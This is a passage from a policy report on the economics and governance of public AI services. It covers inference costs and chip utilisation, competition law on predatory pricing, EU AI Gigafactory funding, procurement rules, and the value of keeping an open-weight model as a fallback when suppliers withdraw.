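At 70% utilisation, a public service that rents at $2.74 is slightly cheaper than Luna. It is twice as expensive at 30% and six times as expensive at 10%. These figures understate the public service's disadvantage, because Luna is more than a year newer than the public service's model and almost certainly better.

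A national service would struggle to keep its chips 59% busy because most of its users sleep at the same time. If they used all its capacity for eight hours a day and a tenth of it for the other sixteen, utilisation would average 40%. A company with customers on every continent can keep its chips busier overnight. The public service could also use its idle chips at night, by letting researchers use them or by saving work that isn't urgent for those hours.

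Owning chips would help a service that is sure of its demand. The $1.17 in the table is SemiAnalysis's estimate of what an H100 costs a company that buys chips on an enormous scale, and few public bodies could match it. The gap between owning and renting is wider for newer chips. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 744B · Performance per Dollar* puts such a company's cost for a B200 at $1.73 an hour. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026), a Korean news report on the shortage of AI chips, says renters were paying $6.75 in early September. The rent for an H100 had risen by 22% in a month, which an owner would have avoided.

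Larger models can compare better with their private rivals on price. In SemiAnalysis' *Running GLM-5 on B200*, each chip processed 2,792 tokens a second of GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. At $6.75 per chip per hour, that comes to 67 cents per million tokens at full capacity and $2.24 at 30% utilisation. OpenAI's mid-priced GPT-6.2 Sol would cost $2.89 per million tokens for the same mix of input and output. Sol may well be the better model, but a public host has room to compete on price because companies charge much more for their mid-priced models than for their cheapest.

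Willison warns that a model's price per token can make it look cheaper or more expensive to use than it is, because some models use far more tokens than others to solve the same problem. Artificial Analysis found that at their second-highest or highest effort settings, Luna cost about 10 cents per task and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 about 25 cents, although both had the same basic price per token. A public service should therefore test models on its own work before using the formula to choose one.

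### Losing users makes each answer more expensive

If a service keeps the same model and chip but falls from 70% utilisation to 30%, its rent stays at $2.74 an hour while its cost per million tokens rises from 12 cents to 28. It then loses its price advantage over Luna.

This is because a chip has to move the model's weights out of memory to produce each token, which takes much of the time. When many people use the service at once, the chip can move the weights once and produce a token for each person. Signal65's *AI On-Premises* (2025) measured this with gpt-oss-120b on an H200, a slightly newer chip. With one request at a time, the chip produced 188 tokens a second. With 128 requests at once, it produced 3,968, although each user got only 31 tokens a second and waited about three and a half seconds for the first. At September's rent of $4.56 an hour, the cost per million output tokens would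 fall from $6.74 to 32 cents.

A chip can therefore be busy all day serving one user at a time and still produce less than 5% of what it could. Newer equipment is even harder to use fully. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes a November test of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 system, which generated 804 tokens a second when handling five simultaneous requests and 48,929 when handling 1,536. A small public service that bought the most efficient machine available might get very little of that efficiency.

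When users leave, a service that rents many chips can limit the rise in its cost per token by returning some. One with ten chips at 70% utilisation that loses half its users could return five and pay the same per token as before. A service with one chip can't return it and keep running, and one that owns its chips can only find other work for them. A service that must answer quickly at busy times also has to keep spare capacity.

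The loss of users to private platforms can reinforce itself even if no one votes to cut the public service's budget. As users leave, each answer costs more, so a service that charges for its answers must find more public money or raise its price, which can drive away more users. A free service with a fixed budget is less exposed because its total bill does not rise. It is more like American transit agencies, which carried fewer passengers per mile after Uber arrived while legislators kept funding the service.

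### Staff, security and shared software

The example leaves out staff costs. At 30% utilisation, the single H100 would answer about 26,000 requests a day of the size in the SemiAnalysis test, for about $2,000 a month in rent. If engineers, security and user support cost another $50,000 a month, they would add $7.07 to the cost of every million tokens and make the service about 50 times as expensive as Luna. If the same team could run 100 chips at the same utilisation, staff would add only 7 cents, and a million tokens would cost 35 cents in total. For a small service, sharing a team with other public bodies would save much more than finding cheaper chips.

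Tan and colleagues point out that the downloaded weights of an open model lack much of what people expect from a private service, including search, connections to other software, uptime guarantees and regular improvements. They also say that open models are often less safe than closed ones, because testing and monitoring take sustained work that volunteers and poorly funded groups can't reliably provide. A public body that hosts an open model takes on that work, and the blame if something goes wrong.

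Hosts also rely on software that other people maintain. One important example is llama.cpp, a free program for running language models on personal computers. Popular tools such as Ollama and LM Studio build on it. For *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, Lee, Li and Widder (2026) reviewed 7,681 changes the project accepted between March 2023 and March 2026 and tried to identify who made them.

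Companies that release models did little of the work to make them run. Lee and colleagues found that, across 69 families of models, the median owner had contributed nothing to the code for its own family. Owners made 6.7% of the changes, compared with 34.4% by llama.cpp's core team and 30.2% by people whose employers the researchers couldn't identify. Some of those people may work for model companies, so the owners' true share could be higher. The count also gives a small correction the same weight as a major addition. Even so, unless a public laboratory pays someone to make its model work or persuades the core team to do so, it can't assume the model will run on people's computers.

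The program has also become less independent. Individuals made about 65% of the changes in its first months but only about 30% by 2026. Chip companies do much of the work to support their own products, and by 2026 Nvidia was making about half of the changes to a component meant to work with any company's chips. In February 2026 the core team became employees of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The code is still free, so anyone could copy it and continue developing it if Hugging Face stopped maintaining it, but they would have to find and pay engineers who understood it.

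Lee and colleagues recommend lasting public funding for software of this kind. That seems a good use of a modest budget, because every public project that uses the software would benefit without having to attract users away from ChatGPT. The study applies most directly to those who run models on their own machines, such as the Basel news site that uses Apertus. Large services often use other programs, including vLLM, which SemiAnalysis used in its gpt-oss-120b tests.

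### If developers stop releasing weights

Hosting is cheap because somebody else pays to train the models, and they could stop. Tan and colleagues point out that the licence for Meta's Llama is explicitly revocable, so a public body could lose the legal right to use weights it already has. Before a public body builds a service on a model, its lawyers should check whether the licence can be revoked.

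Chinese companies are the largest source of open models. Llama.cpp supports 36 model designs from them, compared with 18 from large American technology companies and 20 from universities and other academic institutions. If the Chinese companies stopped, the best alternative at first would be Amazon's Ergo, and the lag behind private models would grow from about three months to six on Raschka's measure. That would hardly matter to a translation service, but it might matter to a service that helps programmers. Governments could also interrupt the supply. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 but decided against it.

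Companies will probably keep releasing open models only if they can make money from it. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that businesses will use more open models for repetitive work, and argues that the future of these models depends more on economics than on ability. If so, a public service that pays an open model's developer for support or extra training, rather than only downloading the weights, gives that developer a small reason to release the next one.

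If every company stopped releasing open models, the existing ones would keep working and get cheaper to run as chips improved. But Kimi K3.1 Pro, now about three months behind private models, would be about 15 months behind after a year if private models kept improving at the same pace.

Public laboratories would then be the main source of new open models, and they are much further behind. If they stayed nearly three years behind, as the first Apertus was, they would need about two and a half years to produce anything better than a stored copy of Kimi. Governments that had kept their training teams could use that time to catch up, while the others would first have to hire.

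## Laws, funding rules and purchasing that could keep a public option in use

Governments can do most for public AI by buying its services and by committing money for several years at a time. Competition law is unlikely to help much, because the companies that sell AI below cost still have strong rivals. Fees on private services can raise money for public ones, as they have for transit in New York and Chicago, but there is little evidence that such fees bring users back to public services.

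### Predatory pricing law in the United States

The US Supreme Court set the current test for predatory pricing in 1993, in *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco*. One cigarette maker had accused another of selling generic cigarettes at a loss to force it to raise its own prices. The Court ruled that a plaintiff must prove that its rival priced below "an appropriate measure" of cost and had a reasonable prospect of recouping its losses. To prove the second point, the plaintiff must show that the low prices could drive out or discipline competitors, and that new ones would struggle to enter the market afterwards. The Court reasoned that without recoupment, customers simply pay less.

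Plaintiffs almost never meet this test. Wansley and Weinstein report that plaintiffs once won as many as 78% of reported cases. Their success rate fell to 8% in the seven years after 1975, when an influential article persuaded courts to compare prices with average variable cost, meaning the costs that rise with output. In the first six years after *Brooke Group*, plaintiffs won no cases in the federal courts.

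Predatory pricing cases against start-ups are especially difficult. A company can take over a new market so quickly that a court doubts its lead will last. Many honest companies also price below cost at first, to test a product or attract enough users to make it useful. And a plaintiff has to prove, perhaps years in advance, that the company will recoup its losses.

Two cases against Uber show how much the outcome can depend on the remaining competitors. A claim by Flywheel, another ride-hailing company, failed because it didn't explain why Lyft couldn't hold Uber's prices down. In 2020, a court refused to dismiss a claim by Sidecar. Sidecar had argued that where Lyft was much smaller, it would match passengers with drivers less efficiently, so many people would stay with Uber even if Uber charged more.

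A plaintiff suing OpenAI would have to explain why Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese companies wouldn't undercut a price rise. That would be hard after the price war of August 2026. Sidecar's argument would also be hard to apply, because a chatbot user doesn't need other users nearby the way a passenger needs drivers.

### The European test

European Union law is easier on plaintiffs in one important respect, which is that they don't have to prove recoupment. But it applies only to companies that already dominate a market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026) set out three possibilities for a dominant company:

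- If its price is below average variable cost, the price is predatory.
- If its price is above average variable cost but below average total cost, the price is predatory only if it is part of a plan to eliminate or reduce competition.
- If its price is above average total cost, the price is not predatory.

The European Commission can prove a predatory plan from internal emails, or from how long the low prices lasted, their scale and whom they targeted. It notes that EU courts have never accepted a dominant company's argument that its predatory prices did not harm competition.

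Proving dominance is therefore the main obstacle. A market share of 50% or more over a sustained period is normally enough, and the Commission considers dominance unlikely below 40%. For free services, user numbers can be a better measure of market share than sales. The Commission also lists large datasets and computing power as possible barriers to new AI companies, but it warns that a high share may not last in a fast-growing market with short innovation cycles.

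Critics disagree about how far the guidelines go. White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines* (2026) describes them as a retreat from a 2024 draft that the firm says drew heavy criticism. Abbott (2026), in *Competing Too Well*, objects that the Commission has kept considerable discretion to decide when vigorous competition becomes unlawful.

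### Proposed reforms and the case for low prices

Wansley and Weinstein want American courts to drop the recoupment requirement. They see no realistic chance of that, so they also propose a smaller change. A plaintiff could meet the requirement by proving that investors counted on the company to eliminate or discipline its rivals and believed it had a reasonable prospect of recoupment. A jury could infer this partly from the investors' willingness to fund losses for years.

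This test would be easier to meet in a case against OpenAI, whose investors have funded very large losses. But they may have expected to profit from advertising, cheaper computing or better models, none of which requires driving competitors out of the market.

The usual objection to such reforms is that they would punish low prices. A company that feared a lawsuit might charge more than it needed to, so customers would lose a discount today to prevent a price rise that might never happen. Kaplow (2018), in *Recoupment and Predatory Pricing Analysis*, agrees that this is the main drawback of predatory pricing law, but thinks recoupment, or earning back losses later, is a poor way to tell innocent companies from guilty ones. A company that sells cheaply to promote a new product, or to gain experience that will lower its costs, also expects to recover its losses. Kaplow argues that courts should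 directly compare the possible explanations for a low price and consider how much harm a mistaken verdict would do under each.

Falling costs give AI companies an unusually good innocent explanation for selling below cost. If the cost of running a model halves in six months, a company can reasonably sell at a small loss now and expect the same price to be profitable within months. Wansley and Weinstein want to penalise only sustained below-cost pricing that leads to market power, and they admit there is no easy way to tell which pricing qualifies.

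Their other proposal, that large private companies should publish basic accounts, carries less risk because it wouldn't ban any price. Anthropic's listing documents have already shown how useful such accounts can be. A government could better decide whether to buy its own computers if it knew whether OpenAI's prices covered the company's costs.

### A $200 subscription under both tests

SemiAnalysis's June 2026 tests implied that a subscriber who used the full allowance of OpenAI's $200 plan would cost the company about $3,500 in computing. If staff, marketing and training add $90 per subscriber, and a court treats only computing as a variable cost, then whether the $200 price covers variable cost depends on how much of the allowance subscribers use on average.

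| Average use | Computing | All costs | EU test, if OpenAI is dominant | US test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | $70 | $160 | Lawful | Lawful |
| 4% | $140 | $230 | Predatory only if part of a plan against competitors | Probably lawful, since many courts count only costs that rise with output |
| 10% | $350 | $440 | Predatory | Predatory only if recoupment is likely |

OpenAI would probably win in the United States even at 10%, because competitors could stop it from recouping its losses. In Europe, the Commission would first have to show that OpenAI was dominant, which is doubtful for programming plans while Anthropic sells a very similar one. But the guidelines allow a case against a company that dominates one market and prices below cost in a closely linked one, so the Commission could try to argue that OpenAI was using its position in consumer chat to win over programmers.

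ChatGPT's free tier competes more directly with public chatbots, but it would be harder to challenge. Under the guidelines, the Commission may count revenue from advertisers as well as users when a service is free. If advertising covers the cost of free chats, a price of zero isn't predatory.

A case could also take too long to save a public service. The Commission fined the chipmaker Qualcomm in 2019 for prices it had charged about a decade earlier, and an EU court did not uphold the main findings until 2024. Winning might keep people using the public service by making its rival more expensive, but it wouldn't pay for the service's staff or computers.

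### Guaranteed demand and the AI Gigafactories

A government can also promise to buy computing before anyone builds it. The EU plans to use this approach for its AI Gigafactories, very large data centres for training and running AI models. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) lets the EU pay up to 17% of the capital cost of a site's computing infrastructure, or commit to buying computing time of the same value. The participating countries must at least match the EU's contribution. A private consortium pays for the rest, including all running costs.

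In July 2026 the EU's joint supercomputing body, EuroHPC, invited bids for up to seven AI gigafactory sites. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that each site is expected to cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion, and that EuroHPC chose to buy computing time instead of helping to pay for construction. A winning consortium therefore has to raise the money first, but it can show lenders that part of its future income is certain.

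The figures in this table come from Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), an EU website, and Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026).

| | Four medium sites | Three large sites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advanced AI chips per site | At least 75,000 | At least 100,000 |
| EU money per site, first phase | Up to €100 million | Up to €200 million |
| EU money per site, second phase | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

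The EU's share of funding for AI gigafactories is €1 billion in the first phase and €4 billion in the second. With matching national money, public bodies would spend up to €10 billion. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) puts expected private investment at more than €20 billion.

Suppose a site's computing infrastructure costs €3 billion. At the maximum rate, the EU would commit to buying €510 million of computing time, and the countries involved would match it. Public bodies would then have about a third of the capacity for at least five years. The operator would be paid for that third even if nobody used it, which addresses the problem of idle chips.

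Under the regulation, public bodies can use the EU's share of computing time free of charge, and small companies can do the same for their own innovation work. The EU can also give free computing time to projects that develop open frontier models, which the projects must then make widely available to public authorities. A project like OpenEuroLLM could gain a great deal from this.

The arrangement protects funding better than it protects use. A government could pay for five years of computing time that its own staff do not use. Operators must report each year how much of the EU's computing time people have used, so legislators would know if it went unused.

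Open Future's main criticism is about independence. Operators may fill the remaining capacity by signing up large American cloud companies as major customers, and the services those companies run at the site may be exempt from the EU's sovereignty conditions. Europe could end up paying to reduce the risk of building data centres for the companies it wants to depend on less. Bidders that rely on a few large customers must present a plan with deadlines for finding others, but Open Future doubts that European demand will grow in the direction that the plans for these sites are based on.

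Under the regulation, a body representing the Commission and the countries that pay must approve any change in a site's ultimate ownership, any move of critical equipment out of the EU, and any access agreement with a foreign organisation that could threaten European interests. The chips will still come mostly from abroad, and the Commission has signed letters of intent with the American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure the supply.

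Kapoor (2026), in *Europe’s AI Revolution Runs on Public Infrastructure*, wants governments to demand more in return. For example, a private data centre planned near Rostock in Germany would initially use as much electricity as about 600,000 households but create only around 120 permanent jobs. Kapoor argues that developers should help pay for new power lines and generation, and open publicly funded computing to researchers and smaller firms. The EU regulation already meets part of that last demand by providing for free access.

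The EU's AI gigafactory programme has started slowly. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported on 22 October that no bids had arrived and that the deadline had moved from 12 November to 3 December. The lack of bids is weak evidence of low interest, because consortia often submit large bids at the last moment. Two weeks later, EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) extended the deadline for the medium sites to February 2027 so that countries could finish their budget procedures. At the end of November, El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) reported a further extension to 30 December, presumably for the large sites.

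Selected sites have up to 18 months to begin operating, so many may not open until the second half of 2028. Bidders can count on €1 billion of public money for the first phase, but the €4 billion that is supposed to follow depends on an EU budget that governments haven't yet adopted.

### Purchasing rules that favour open or public models

Public offices already buy software and AI services, so a government can increase the use of public models without setting up a new programme. It could require offices to consider open and public models first, and to explain why if they choose a closed one.

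Before buying a proprietary program, an Italian public office must compare it with software that other public bodies have already developed and with open-source alternatives. It may buy the program only if the comparison shows that none of these would meet its needs.

In 2012 France's prime minister told ministries to favour open-source software. The economist Frank Nagle later estimated that this led people in France to make nearly 600,000 more contributions to open-source projects a year and increased the number of new French IT companies by 9% to 18% a year. The second estimate seems high for an instruction to government offices, since many other things affect how many companies people start. But public purchasing evidently can support the developers who maintain open software, and public AI projects depend heavily on them.

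A preference for open models wouldn't necessarily help public ones, because Alibaba's Qwen would qualify as easily as Apertus. A government that wanted to favour Apertus could require full disclosure of a model's training data, a condition few company models would meet.

Ordinary purchasing rules can work against public AI when the lowest bid wins. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to US federal agencies for $1 for the first year. No public service could compete with that price. EU procurement law requires public buyers to ask for an explanation of any bid that seems abnormally low, and lets them reject it if the explanation is unsatisfactory. Buyers could also compare bids on their cost over five years, including the cost of switching suppliers if the price went up.

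Extra public customers can make a small service much cheaper per answer. The single-chip service described in the last section handled about 26,000 requests a day at 30% utilisation, and needed 59% to match the price of OpenAI's cheapest model. Adding about 1,250 officials who each make 20 requests a day would raise utilisation to that level, provided that some of the work, such as translating long documents, could wait until night.

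Requiring officials to use public models could leave them with worse tools. For example, a rule that forced Zurich's information service to use Apertus would give residents less reliable answers. Requiring officials only to test public models and explain their choice avoids this problem and helps the developers of those models learn what they need to improve.

### Separating companies and requiring equal access

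Lawmakers have often applied special rules to railways, telephone networks and other services that many businesses need. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have proposed similar rules for AI. One is separation, which would stop a company that rents out computing from also owning a business that develops models. Another is equal access, which would require such a company to serve all customers on the same terms.

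In 1906 the US Congress barred railways from transporting most goods they had produced themselves, because they could otherwise favour their own coal over that of other mines. A cloud company could likewise give its own models the newest chips and make a public laboratory wait. Separating cloud businesses from model development would prevent this, and would also stop companies from using cloud profits to subsidise their models.

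EU competition law already prohibits a related practice called margin squeeze. This happens when a company that dominates the supply of something its competitors need sets its prices so that they can't make a profit. AI coding tools look a little like this. Anthropic's heavy subscribers pay far less than they would at API prices, so a rival coding tool that bought Anthropic's models through the API could not match the offer. But the European Commission could act only if Anthropic dominated the supply of models, and rival tools can buy from OpenAI or use an open-weight model instead.

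Separation could make AI less competitive. Amazon and Google have invested heavily in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. If the law had banned these investments, there might be fewer strong AI companies today, and Google might have a larger lead. Some integration also lowers costs, and Google's use of its own chips for Gemini may be an example.

Equal access does not stop a cloud company from charging everyone the same high price. A regulator would therefore have to judge what price is fair in a market where the rent for one chip rose 22% in a month. When chips are scarce, the regulator would also have to decide who gets them first.

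Such rules can be hard to keep in place. American regulators required internet providers to treat all traffic equally in 2015, repealed the rule in 2017 and restored it in 2024, and a court struck it down in January 2025. Another problem is that a small country like Switzerland can't break up Amazon, though it can regulate the terms on which foreign companies serve Swiss customers. The EU's Data Act does this by requiring cloud companies to help customers move elsewhere, and from January 2027 it will ban most charges for switching. These rules would make it somewhat easier for a project like the Inference Utility to leave Amazon.

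### What cities did about ride-hailing

New York and Chicago both made ride-hailing passengers help pay for public transit. Chicago charged a fee of 15 cents per trip in 2018, raised it to 20 cents in 2019, and gave the money to its transit agency. The fee brought in about $16 million in its first year. Because the income was predictable, the agency could borrow against it to pay for $179 million of improvements, mostly to railway tracks.

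In January 2020 Chicago raised its total charge on a solo ride-hail trip to or from downtown on a weekday from 72 cents to $3. The charge for a shared trip was $1.25. The city expected the increase to raise another $40 million a year, but used most of this to fill a gap in its general budget. The effect on travel is hard to judge because the pandemic emptied downtown about ten weeks later.

New York's fee was much larger. From February 2019, passengers paid $2.75 for each ride-hailing trip that started in, ended in or passed through Manhattan south of 96th Street, or 75 cents if they shared the ride. The state expected the charges on taxis and ride-hailing to raise about $400 million a year for transit. In January 2025 a separate congestion toll added $1.50 to ride-hailing trips in the busiest part of Manhattan. Governor Hochul had suspended that toll weeks before it was due to start in 2024,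 then revived it with the main charge for cars cut from $15 to $9.

A similar fee on AI could pay for a modest public programme. South Korea has about 1.8 million paying users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Charging each $1 a month would raise about $22 million a year, close to half of Singapore's total budget for its two national models. Subscribers would probably bear most of the cost, as ride-hailing passengers do. Free users would be harder to charge, so a government might tax advertising revenue instead.

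In August 2018 New York also capped the number of ride-hailing cars by halting most new licences, with an exception for wheelchair-accessible vehicles. The cap slowed the growth in traffic, but it also protected the companies that already had plenty of drivers. Juno, a smaller app, closed the following year, and its owner partly blamed the city's new regulations. A cap on private AI would be even harder to justify, because an extra ChatGPT user doesn't slow down a public chatbot the way an extra car slows down a bus.

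Other places have paid private companies to provide public services. In 2017 the Canadian town of Innisfil began subsidising Uber trips instead of starting a bus line. The scheme was popular, and its cost rose from about C$150,000 in the first year to a budget of C$900,000 for 2019. The town raised fares by a dollar and limited residents to 30 subsidised trips a month. Unlike a town with a bus line, Innisfil had to pay for every extra trip. Malta has similarly given its citizens ChatGPT Plus. Its costs could also rise if OpenAI charges more once people rely on the service.

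### Cost, speed and political support

| Tool | Cost to the government | Time before it helps | What could undo it | What it mainly protects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predatory pricing cases | Lawyers and economists | Often five years or more | An appeal, or new enforcement priorities | Use |
| Guaranteed demand | From thousands to billions of dollars | Months for existing services, about two years for new sites | The next budget, once contracts expire | Funding |
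| Purchasing rules | Staff time for testing, and sometimes higher prices | One to three years, as old contracts end | A new government | Use |
| Separation and equal access | A permanent regulator | Several years | Courts, or a new government | Independence |
| Fees on private services | Very little, since users pay | About a year | Opposition from users, or diversion to the general budget | Funding |

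Purchasing rules are the best place for most governments to start because they are cheap, even a single city can adopt them, and they bring in users whose work suits a public model. Ministers can easily reverse them, so they work better alongside a contract that lasts several years. A new government can cancel next year's grant more easily than it can break a signed agreement.

Long contracts carry a risk because computing equipment ages quickly. A city that agreed to rent particular chips for five years could be paying for computing that nobody wanted by the third. It would do better to buy a stated amount of work at a stated quality, such as a million pages of translation a year with no more than an agreed number of errors. The supplier could then switch to newer chips and better models, and the city could refuse to pay if the translations weren't good enough.

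## What governments lose if no public option remains

A government without a public option could still get most of what it wants from AI companies if several of them compete for its business and the law lets it demand information. But it would find it hard to replace staff who have run AI systems themselves and a fallback that no foreign government can switch off. A public option could provide both without large numbers of ordinary users.

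Governance leverage is a government's practical ability to get AI companies to accept its terms. A public option can increase it in five ways.

| What a public option offers | Public capacity it needs | Closest substitutes | What the substitutes lack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A yardstick for cost and disclosure | A niche service with published accounts | Disclosure laws, competing hosts' prices | Experience of staff costs and idle chips |
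| A credible exit from a supplier | A working fallback | Rival companies, stored open weights | Rivals may obey the same government, and weights need computers and staff |
| Staff who understand the technology | A small team running a real service | Testing bodies, expert regulators | Practice in keeping a service running |
| A system outsiders can inspect | One fully open model | Independent tests, compulsory audits | Training data that anyone can check |
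| Access for people companies neglect | Depends on how many people they neglect | Subsidies, legal duties to serve | Control over the cost |

### A yardstick for cost and disclosure

Officials could use a public operator's knowledge of costs to judge deals such as a recent federal contract. In September 2026 OpenAI agreed to sell its models to US government bodies at half price until the end of 2028, as Will (2026) reports in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*. The discount would cut the price of GPT-6.2 Sol from $2.89 to about $1.45 per million tokens, for the mix of input and output in SemiAnalysis's tests. Running the open-weight model GLM-5 on rented B200 chips would be cheaper only if the government kept the chips more than about 46% busy. Staff costs would raise that threshold, and the comparison assumes that GLM-5 is good enough for the work.

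Anyone can do most of this calculation from published speed tests and chip rental prices. Commercial hosts of open-weight models also publish their prices. A public operator mainly adds knowledge of how busy a real service gets and how many staff it needs.

India got a price benchmark by buying computing instead of running it. Its national AI programme asked companies to bid, and the winning prices were below world market rates. Sitaraman and Parek note that the bidders' other customers may now ask for the same rates. But the programme gave work to the lowest bidders first, which raised concerns that companies would supply chips near the end of their useful lives. If they did, their prices would not be a useful benchmark for newer chips.

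A public AI service could show what private companies could reveal about their own services, but the ride-hailing record suggests that legal authority matters more for disclosure than a large public service. When Erhardt, Mucci and colleagues studied San Francisco's buses in *Do transportation network companies increase or decrease transit ridership?* (2022), they had no detailed records of where and when people used Uber and Lyft. California regulates ride-hailing at state level, so the city had little power to demand them. The researchers had to scrape the data from the two companies' systems before they could compare it with the bus system's own automated passenger counts.

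Chicago requires ride-hailing companies to report their trips, and it is one of the few cities that publish the records. Slee used them to show that fares had become much harder to predict. In 2019 and 2020, a simple formula based on a trip's distance and duration typically missed the actual fare by about $3.60. From 2021, the typical error was $8.50, which is strong evidence that the companies had moved away from standard rates. But the records leave out drivers' pay, so Slee couldn't tell how much of the extra money went to drivers.

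Both cities had large transit systems, but only the one with a reporting rule got the data. Likewise, a government that wants to know what AI companies charge, log or train on should start with a disclosure law. Running its own AI service could still help it write that law, because its engineers would know which records exist and which matter.

### A credible exit

A supplier's bargaining power over a customer depends on how much it would cost the customer to leave. Suppose an agency pays $1 million a year for a private AI service and is considering a new three-year contract.

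| Alternative | Yearly cost | Cost of switching | Three-year total | Highest yearly price worth paying to stay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public fallback, never tested | $1.5 million | $600,000 | $5.1 million | $1.7 million |
| Public fallback, already tested | $1.5 million | $150,000 | $4.65 million | $1.55 million |
| Rival company | $1.1 million | $600,000 | $3.9 million | $1.3 million |

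The rival limits the price most because it is the cheapest alternative. Testing the public fallback in advance also helps, but the agency has to pay for the tests. If price were the only concern, the agency would do better to encourage competition than to maintain an expensive public service. The public fallback becomes valuable if rivals also raise their prices, refuse the same terms or lose permission to sell.

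US federal agencies faced a price rise in autumn 2026, when promotional deals of $1 or less began to expire. OpenAI replaced its deal of $1 per agency with usage-based billing at half price. Anthropic replaced its $1 offer with usage-based billing at 40% off, according to *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026). Wilkinson describes agencies as contending with a dependency on promotional prices.

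The new bills will depend heavily on a few employees. Suppose an agency has 10,000 staff who each make 20 short requests a day on 250 days a year, and each request uses 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens. At Sonnet 5.5's API prices with a 40% discount, this would cost $27 per person, or $270,000 in total, each year. If 500 of the staff also used AI for programming as heavily as Willison did, they would add about $7.8 million. Wilkinson cites warnings from the analyst firms Gartner and Forrester that usage-based bills are hard to predict.

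The agencies had alternatives, however. Google kept charging $0.47 per agency for Gemini, and *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026) reports that the offer now lasts until 28 February 2027. The government also bargained as one large customer. OpenAI said more than a million government employees already had access to ChatGPT. Its new terms extend to state, local and tribal governments, so even a small town can get the half-price rate without its own public model.

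The government's AI platform, USAi, did not protect agencies from higher prices. It had been free, but Will (2026) reports in *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* that agencies now pay a platform fee plus the cost of whatever they use. A platform that offers other companies' models can make switching between them easier, but it has to pass on what they charge.

The clearest clash over terms of use was between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense. The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on safeguards against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. In February 2026 the department declared the company a supply chain risk and set out to remove Claude from its systems, including Maven, a platform for analysing intelligence.

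The US Department of Defense took most of a year to stop using Anthropic's models. By 10 September it had moved about 90% of its classified work to other companies' models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). It stopped using Claude in early October, more than a month after its target (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, citing the BBC). Emil Michael, the official in charge of the department's research, told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic.

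After the Pentagon ousted Anthropic, its main alternatives were OpenAI, Google and xAI. Stone (2026) reports in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* that generals also began calling smaller military AI companies. For a customer as large as the Pentagon, these rivals served as a substitute for a public option. But the Pentagon depended on them to accept terms that Anthropic had refused. If they had refused too, it would have needed a model it could run itself, such as an open-weight one.

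Austin, Texas, had a similar dispute with ride-hailing companies over its requirement that drivers pass fingerprint-based background checks. Uber and Lyft spent more than $8 million on a campaign to replace the rule, lost a public vote in May 2016 and left two days later. A new nonprofit called RideAustin and smaller apps that accepted the checks soon replaced them, so the city kept both its rule and a ride-hailing service.

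The arrangement lasted about a year. In 2017 Uber and Lyft persuaded the Texas legislature to replace local rules with statewide ones that didn't require fingerprints, and both companies returned to Austin. RideAustin lost many of its passengers and closed in 2020. Having other apps protected Austin when the two companies left, but it didn't stop the state from overruling the city.

**Withdrawal.** In 2024 Lockwood asked when a major technology company had ever withheld a critical product over a political difference. Anthropic's refusal partly answers the question, since the company withheld permission for two uses but was willing to supply its product for all others. A government was responsible for the most serious withdrawal so far.

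In June 2026 the US government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and a more powerful related model, Mythos 5. Froman explains in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including some of the employees who maintained the models. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate Americans from everyone else. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* that the company disabled both models worldwide and called the order disproportionate.

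Anthropic had given about 200 organisations early access to a preview version of Mythos, and the American companies Dragos and Cisco kept theirs. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was among those that lost access (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*). About two weeks after the order, the US government let Anthropic supply some "trusted" American companies (South China Morning Post, 2026, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*). After a review, the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

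A modest public model can keep routine work going, but it can't do everything the most advanced models can. An office that used Fable 5 to translate letters could have got through those weeks with a stored open-weight model. ENISA would have had more trouble, because Mythos was unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities.

A contract with a second American company offers little protection against this risk, since the US government could give it the same order. Froman says other countries must choose between models they could lose at any time and domestic models or open ones, mostly from China, which are a step behind and carry their own risks. A ministry could do both by using the best private model every day and keeping an open one on computers in its own country, with staff who practise switching to it a few times a year.

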